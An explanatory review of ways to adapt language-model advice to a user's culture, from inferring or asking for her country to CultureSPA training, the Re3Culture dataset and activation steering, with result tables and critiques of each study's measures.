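The developers of the counselling app have at least four ways to handle the woman's culture. They can infer it from her language or location, ask for her country, ask what matters to her, or present several reasonable views.

| Design | Main benefit | Risk of stereotyping | Privacy cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer her culture | No effort for the user | High, and she can't see the guess | High, since she never agreed to it | Surveys, local knowledge questions |
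| Ask for her country | She knows what the app uses | High if she is unlike the national average | Low | Mostly surveys; some advice, stories and emails |
| Ask what matters to her | Can fit her as an individual | Low, unless the questions steer her | Can be high, but she chooses what to reveal | Value personas on surveys only; stated customs on advice |
| Present several views | Doesn't need to know who she is | Moderate, if views carry national labels | None | Tests of which views replies cover |

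**Inferring her culture.** Language alone is a weak cue to a user's culture. In the survey experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, the prompt's language usually moved answers slightly away from those of the matching population. Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar weakness in questions with local answers, such as which name is common where the user lives. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when an English prompt stated the country than when the prompt was only in the local language. Asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, GPT-4o answered "orange", although it had the information that pumpkins in Japan are usually green.

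However, small cues can have a large effect. Most of the difference disappeared when Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question. If the same happens with advice, the woman could get an "Indian" reply because she mentioned what she cooked for her father.

Some developers want models to make such guesses deliberately. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs such as indirectness or respect for hierarchy in a conversation and then lists the user's most likely countries or regions of origin. This builds a stereotype into the first step, so the system may classify an indirect German as Japanese. Using location data would lead to different mistakes, such as classifying an Indian living in Berlin as German. Users can't correct a guess they don't know about, and they may have good reasons not to reveal where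 they come from.

**The app can ask the user for her country.** She can refuse to answer, and the app can show her the setting and let her change it. But the app's developers still have to decide what to do with the answer. In the experiment by Wedgwood and colleagues, just telling the models the user's country brought their survey answers only slightly closer to local ones, if at all. The researchers also told the models to answer as if they were from that country, or to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer these two instructions brought the models' answers to the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

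| Model | Model answers as if from there | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, for countries that differ strongly from the models' defaults, such as Jordan, and on subjects such as religion. It was weak for Britain, Canada and the United States, and on questions about trust in institutions. An app could use such predictions to tell users how people in their country tend to see a problem, and keep that description separate from its advice. Users would then learn about local opinion without the app assuming that they share it.

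Outside surveys, naming a country in the prompt has had mixed results. In the experiment by Arif and colleagues, it made advice match documented customs more often, and in the study by Tenzer and colleagues, tailored prompts improved the tone of translated emails. But when Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, stating the country made the stories more alike, and a model acting as judge found them more stereotypical. More specific labels might help. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) tests combinations such as "Chinese, Buddhist", but an app using these would have to ask users about their religion and ethnicity, which are much more sensitive than their country.

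The app could ask what matters to her, including whether she shares her father's expectation that she will stay and what she would regret most in five years. It would probably learn more from her answers than from the word "India". Abels and colleagues' results with personas support this approach, but only on surveys and for whole populations. The best evidence on advice comes from Arif and colleagues, whose models matched a local custom in more than nine cases out of ten when the prompt described the custom and named the country. But a custom is not a personal value, and Arif and colleagues did not check whether the advice suited a particular user.

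The model also has to act on what she says. Mahajan and colleagues found that a ranking of values in the system prompt did not reliably change a model's choices, so the developers would need to test whether the advice changes when the user's answers do. The questions can also steer her. If the app asks about her career before it asks about her father, it suggests that her career comes first. Her answers may reveal her religion or a family conflict, so the app should ask only what the problem requires and shouldn't store the answers by default.

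**Presenting several views.** This is Overton pluralism, and models already tend towards it when they can answer freely. The reply could set out the case for going, for staying, and for asking the employer to wait. This needs no personal data, and it doesn't stereotype her unless the reply labels staying as the "Indian" option and going as the "Western" one.

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a test of such replies has to check both coverage (whether the reply includes the views people hold) and validity (whether people consider the views it includes defensible). Suppose people hold four reasonable views of the job offer. A reply that lists three of them and two other views has a coverage of 3/4 and a validity of 3/5. A model can raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible, but its validity will then fall. Wu and Bodhwani name two tests that use human judgements, OvertonBench and PluralEval.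 They caution that the result depends on who supplied the views and who judged them, and that automated judges need checking against people, especially on unfamiliar perspectives.

An app can offer a wider range of views by consulting several models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models trained for different communities each contribute and another model summarises the results. Using several models makes the app slower and more complicated, and the summary can still leave out a minority's view.

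A balanced reply may also influence her. Rahman and colleagues instructed the models in their experiment never to recommend an action, yet participants' stated values shifted temporarily towards personal goals. Apparently no study has tested whether people in different countries make better decisions after reading several views than after reading one recommendation.

### What to tell the user, and when not to let her choose

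Researchers have so far tested optimised prompts and value personas only on surveys, so a company that adopts either needs to test it on real requests for advice. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reflected a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly but favoured men when they generated media in local languages.

Users also need to know what the app has assumed about them. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to being open when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways. Personalisation and localisation in products such as ChatGPT may change only the lowest-ranking principles, except where the law requires more. According to *Our approach to localization*, the company is exploring pilot versions for individual countries under these rules. A public policy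 helps, but the woman would learn more about her own reply from a visible setting such as "Advice for: India", and a button to remove it would let her compare the replies with and without it.

For advice about her own life, the most promising combination is to ask what matters to her, use her country only for practical facts such as the care available there, and present several views if she is undecided. The care agency should not use this approach, because a single rating can't reflect both her values and her father's. The agency has to choose one standard for all families and defend it to both her and her father.

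## Changing the model: cultural training data and activation steering

A system prompt can only use what a model has already learned. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) names this as a limit of prompting. An instruction to answer for Ethiopia, for example, won't help much if the model learned little about Ethiopian values in pre-training. Further training can add the missing knowledge because it changes the model's parameters. It may also shift a value that is hard to change by prompting, as Zhang and colleagues found for tradition in one small model. Developers rarely have to retrain the whole model. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original parameters and trains a small extra set called an adapter.

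### What a model learns from surveys, preferences and conversations

Training examples made from survey data usually pair a question with a country's most common answer. A model can learn from them that most Koreans call family very important, but not how to advise a Korean woman whose father wants her to stay.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested how far survey answers carry over to another task. They trained separate adapters for ten cultures on World Values Survey data, then had each adapter judge whether texts from all ten were offensive. An adapter trained on Korean answers should do best on Korean texts, so they calculated

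distinctiveness = average over cultures of (own adapter's score / best adapter's score)

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. A result of 1 means every culture's own adapter did best. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.76 with survey data. When the researchers added NormAd, a collection of everyday situations with the local norm for each, the result rose to 0.89, and the average score on the offensiveness task rose from 29.6 to 40.9 out of 100.

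The other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, gained only 0.02 in distinctiveness, and their scores on the task barely changed. Adding Wikipedia articles to the survey data helped Llama slightly but made the other two less distinctive. The paper's claim that such texts consistently help therefore holds only for NormAd. Survey training also cut Llama's share of unusable answers from 21% to 11%, so a higher score after training can mean that the model has learned to answer in the right format.

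Preference data consist of replies that people compared or rated, and the model learns to write more like the ones they preferred. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* examined the reasons people gave for their preferences in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects. The conversations came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries rated models' replies. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. The 11.4% is probably too low, because some people may call a reply helpful when it fits their values. Training a model on these choices doesn't separate the two reasons either.

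Conversations can show how someone applies a value. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* had models play roles in invented social situations, then trained models on the resulting dialogues. This brought several models closer to human values, but the dialogues may contain stereotypes from the models that wrote them.

Training can also help some people more than others. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, training on the values of groups within Singapore carried over to groups and question formats the model had not seen. But the gains were unequal, and some existing biases grew worse, even though the training data weighted the groups equally.

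### CultureSPA: training on the model's own answers

Human data are scarce for many countries. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the need for them with CultureSPA, a method that has the model produce its own training data.

Xu and colleagues started with 260 World Values Survey questions and used Llama 3 8B to generate about 12,850 similar ones. The model answered each question once with no country in the prompt and once for each of 18 countries. The researchers kept a question and a country's answer for training only if that answer differed from the one given with no country. This left 62,127 question-answer pairs, about 27% of the total, and they trained a single adapter on all of them. The prompt still named the country during training and testing, so the method was not designed to change the model's answers to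 users who don't say where they live.

The test used the original 260 questions and compared the model's answers r with each country's most common answers a:

score = 100 × (1 − √(sum of (a − r)²) / largest possible distance)

| Prompt in the test | Untrained | CultureSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 |
| Country named, plus a request to compare cultures | 67.50 | 67.77 |
| Country named, plus five real survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 |
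| Country named, plus both additions | 67.66 | 69.11 |

With the simplest prompt, training removed about 3% of the remaining distance. Asking the untrained model to compare cultures removed slightly more. The best result came from combining the training with both additions to the prompt.

Xu and colleagues report that the gains were steadier for underrepresented cultures, especially African ones. With the simplest prompt, however, the four African countries gained 0.98 points on average, compared with 1.10 for the other fourteen countries, and Ethiopia's score fell. The African countries gained more than three points on average only when the prompt also contained real survey answers. The method is therefore weakest when the model has only its own knowledge to use, the situation Xu and colleagues designed it for.

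CultureSPA doesn't check whether a changed answer is right. When Luther and Brown told GPT-5 to answer for Japan, its individualism score fell far below Japan's real one. CultureSPA would have kept answers like those because they changed. It would also have discarded any question on which the model gave the same answer for Nigeria as by default, even if Nigerians do give that answer. The training set contains only questions on which the model's answer for a country differs from its default answer, so training on it could exaggerate the differences between countries.

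Two results from Xu and colleagues indicate that the changed answers contained some real information, not only stereotypes. First, training on the same number of unchanged answers made the match with human data worse for Asian and African countries, and a random mixture did less well than the changed answers. Second, after training on the changed answers, the similarities between countries in the model's answers were closer to those in the human data. It is hard to tell how much stereotype the changed answers also contained, because the score averages over 260 questions.

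### Re3Culture: asking people what they would answer and why

The alternative is to pay people to provide the data. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* presents Re3Culture (October 2026), a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers screened participants for lasting ties to their culture, such as nationality, language and length of residence, and recruited across ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

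The situations came from earlier datasets, questions written by models and logs of real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.2 removed questions that needed no value judgement and searched the web for evidence that people face the remaining ones in real life. Other filters kept questions on which models gave different answers for different cultures. Participants then chose from the remaining questions, and could use one only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance, plausibility and cultural distinctiveness.

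For each question, participants chose the relevant values from a list, adding any that were missing, and ranked them. They wrote the answer they would recommend and described answers that would be inappropriate. They did all this twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected. They also wrote general principles for topics such as family and work, and filled in the Schwartz and Hofstede questionnaires. The resulting dataset contains more than 6,000 answered questions and 20,000 principles.

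The ranking records priorities that the answer alone leaves out. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared most about accuracy and the second about public order. They might well disagree about a true report that caused a panic, and a model trained only on their conclusions would have no way to predict that disagreement.

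The Schwartz questionnaires barely predicted the rankings. A participant's scores put two values in the right order for a given situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weight participants gave each value depended heavily on the subject of the question. On law and social justice, participants in the four countries gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A model that has learned "Asian users value conformity" would therefore be wrong about decisions like the one facing the woman with the job offer, although questions about family duty may look different.

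The researchers did not train a model on Re3Culture, so they have not tested whether it improves one. They compared the participants with existing models, including 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained on six older collections of survey answers, synthetic answers and highly rated replies. Telling models to answer for a particular culture brought their questionnaire answers closer to people's, but did not consistently do so for the realistic questions. Even a random subset of the participants represented the whole community better than the models did.

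The simulated people were usually closer to adults under 45 than to older ones, and in Singapore they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture tested, they matched what participants thought their community expected better than what they wanted themselves. If that carries over to advice, a model adapted to the woman's culture would base its advice more on what people there think their community expects than on what they want themselves.

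Re3Culture is biased toward cultural differences, because participants had to choose questions on which they expected their culture to differ from others. It is a good source of hard cases but represents ordinary life poorly, so a developer who trains on it should probably add questions on which the four countries agree.

### Adding a direction to the activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer uses. Activation steering adds another list of numbers to these activations while the model runs, without changing its parameters.

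Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used activation steering to shift models' positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the map's ten questions into dilemmas about family, work and law, and kept 600 of them. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each option, so they got a result even when a model would have refused to answer.

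To find a direction for one axis, they fed the model each of 300 dilemmas twice, once followed by the secular option, for instance, and once by the traditional one. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences:

v = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

While the model answered new dilemmas, they added this direction to the activations h in four of its layers:

h′ = h + αv

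The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Real activations have thousands of entries, but a example with two entries shows the calculation. If h is (2.0, 1.0), v is (0.5, −1.0) and α is 0.4, the new activations h + αv are (2.2, 0.6).

The direction contains no information about any country. To match a country, the researchers tuned α on part of the training dilemmas to bring the model as close as possible to that country's place on the map. Some versions also gave the model information about the country in a system prompt. The detailed prompt described a typical person, such as Aarav from India, using the country's average answers to the ten map questions. The table gives the model's distance from each country's real position, measured on the other 300 dilemmas.

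| Model | Country | No prompt or steering | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| | India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| | Mexico | 3.81 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| | Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| | India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| | Mexico | 3.90 | 3.02 | 1.60 |
| | Vietnam | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
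| Llama 3.2 3B | Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| | India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| | Mexico | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| | Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.14 |

Qwen ended up close to all four countries, while Llama hardly moved. Gemma moved a long way, but the prompt alone brought it closer to Denmark and Vietnam than the prompt with steering did.

The small distances for Qwen are less impressive than they look. The prompt told the model how important God is to Aarav, and some of the dilemmas then tested the same thing. The researchers also chose α to minimise the distance they reported, though on different dilemmas. And the prompts describe the typical Dane as "not very happy" and the typical Mexican as "not at all happy". Most people in both countries call themselves happy in surveys, so the happiness scale was probably reversed. Still, steering brought Qwen much closer to Vietnam than the prompt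 alone did, cutting the distance from 2.87 to 0.30.

### Is the coupling of the two axes an error?

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this with

coupling = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

which would be 0 if the axes were independent. With steering alone it was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A push that makes Gemma one unit more secular therefore also shifts it by about three quarters of a unit between survival and self-expression. Adding the detailed prompt lowered Llama's figure to 0.53 but made less difference to the others.

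The researchers suggest that the models reflect a real connection, since more secular countries also tend to value self-expression more (r = 0.474). If countries are spread equally widely on both axes, this correlation means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.47 units higher on the other. But the models' coupling with steering alone was at least 50% stronger. The ratio also doesn't account for direction, so it would be just as high if a model became more secular and *less* self-expressive.

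Some of the movement went the wrong way. In one test, a direction meant to increase self-expression moved Qwen towards it in dilemmas about work but away from it in dilemmas about law, so the total change was close to zero. With Denmark as the target, Gemma moved closer on one axis and further away on the other in all three kinds of dilemma. Copying a correlation among people would not explain either result.

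I think the coupling is partly copied and partly caused by a fault in the method. The dilemmas could be one source of the fault, because if a dilemma about one value also involves another, the direction computed from it will mix the two. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas, their answers were reliably related for six of the ten values, and for trust the relation was negative.

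Even a perfect copy of the correlation would be a problem for advice, because the correlation is between national averages and we can't infer from it how values go together in one person. The woman with the job offer may be both devout and determined to make her own career. If the app's developers steer the model towards tradition to respect her faith, the coupling could also make its advice about the job more cautious, which she didn't ask for.

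### Costs, side effects and stability

| Approach | What a developer needs | Main test | Measured side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureSPA | One graphics processor, no new human answers | Survey answers for 18 countries | Maths score down from 79.3 to 77.9, general knowledge unchanged |
| Survey answers plus NormAd | Existing datasets, one adapter per culture | Judging offensive texts | Knowledge scores varied widely with the data |
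| Re3Culture | Participants, at about $15 to $28.50 an hour each | People compared with existing models | None yet, since nobody in the study trained on it |
| Activation steering | Access to the model's activations | Two-option dilemmas for four countries | Knowledge score down by 1 to 7 percentage points |

The hourly figures for Re3Culture include the recruiting firms' costs. Steering costs much less, since all of Dang and colleagues' experiments took about 18 hours of computing on modest hardware. But a company that rents a closed model normally can't access its activations, which steering requires. Gemma's knowledge score fell the most, from 60.8% to 53.6% with the detailed prompt and steering, and more than half of that drop appeared with the prompt alone.

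None of these tests shows that a model gives better personal advice. CultureSPA and steering both aim at a national average, so they can succeed while ignoring variation within countries. Judging offensive texts is a practical task, but it is very different from helping a daughter make a decision about her father. Re3Culture's questions come closest to real requests, and the obvious next experiment is to train a model on some of its participants' answers and have other participants judge the model's advice.

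Researchers have paid even less attention to incidental variation. Dang and colleagues assigned the options to "A" and "B" at random, which stops a preference for one letter from distorting the average but doesn't show how often swapping the letters changes a choice. They did not test rewordings, and Xu and colleagues' main results don't cover them either. Adilazuarda and colleagues found one worrying side effect of the training data's language. When they trained an untuned Llama model on the same Brazilian survey answers, it scored 46.4 on a test of general knowledge if the answers were in English and 28.8 if they were in Portuguese.

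Training can move a model's answers closer to a country's average while making them less stable. Suppose that, before training, naming India shifts the counselling app's advice by 0.10 and rewording the request shifts it by 0.05. If training raises these shifts to 0.20 and 0.15, the advice may well be closer to the Indian average, but persistence, the ratio of the two shifts, falls from 2 to 1.33. A developer who measured only the distance to the Indian average would judge the training successful without detecting this drop.
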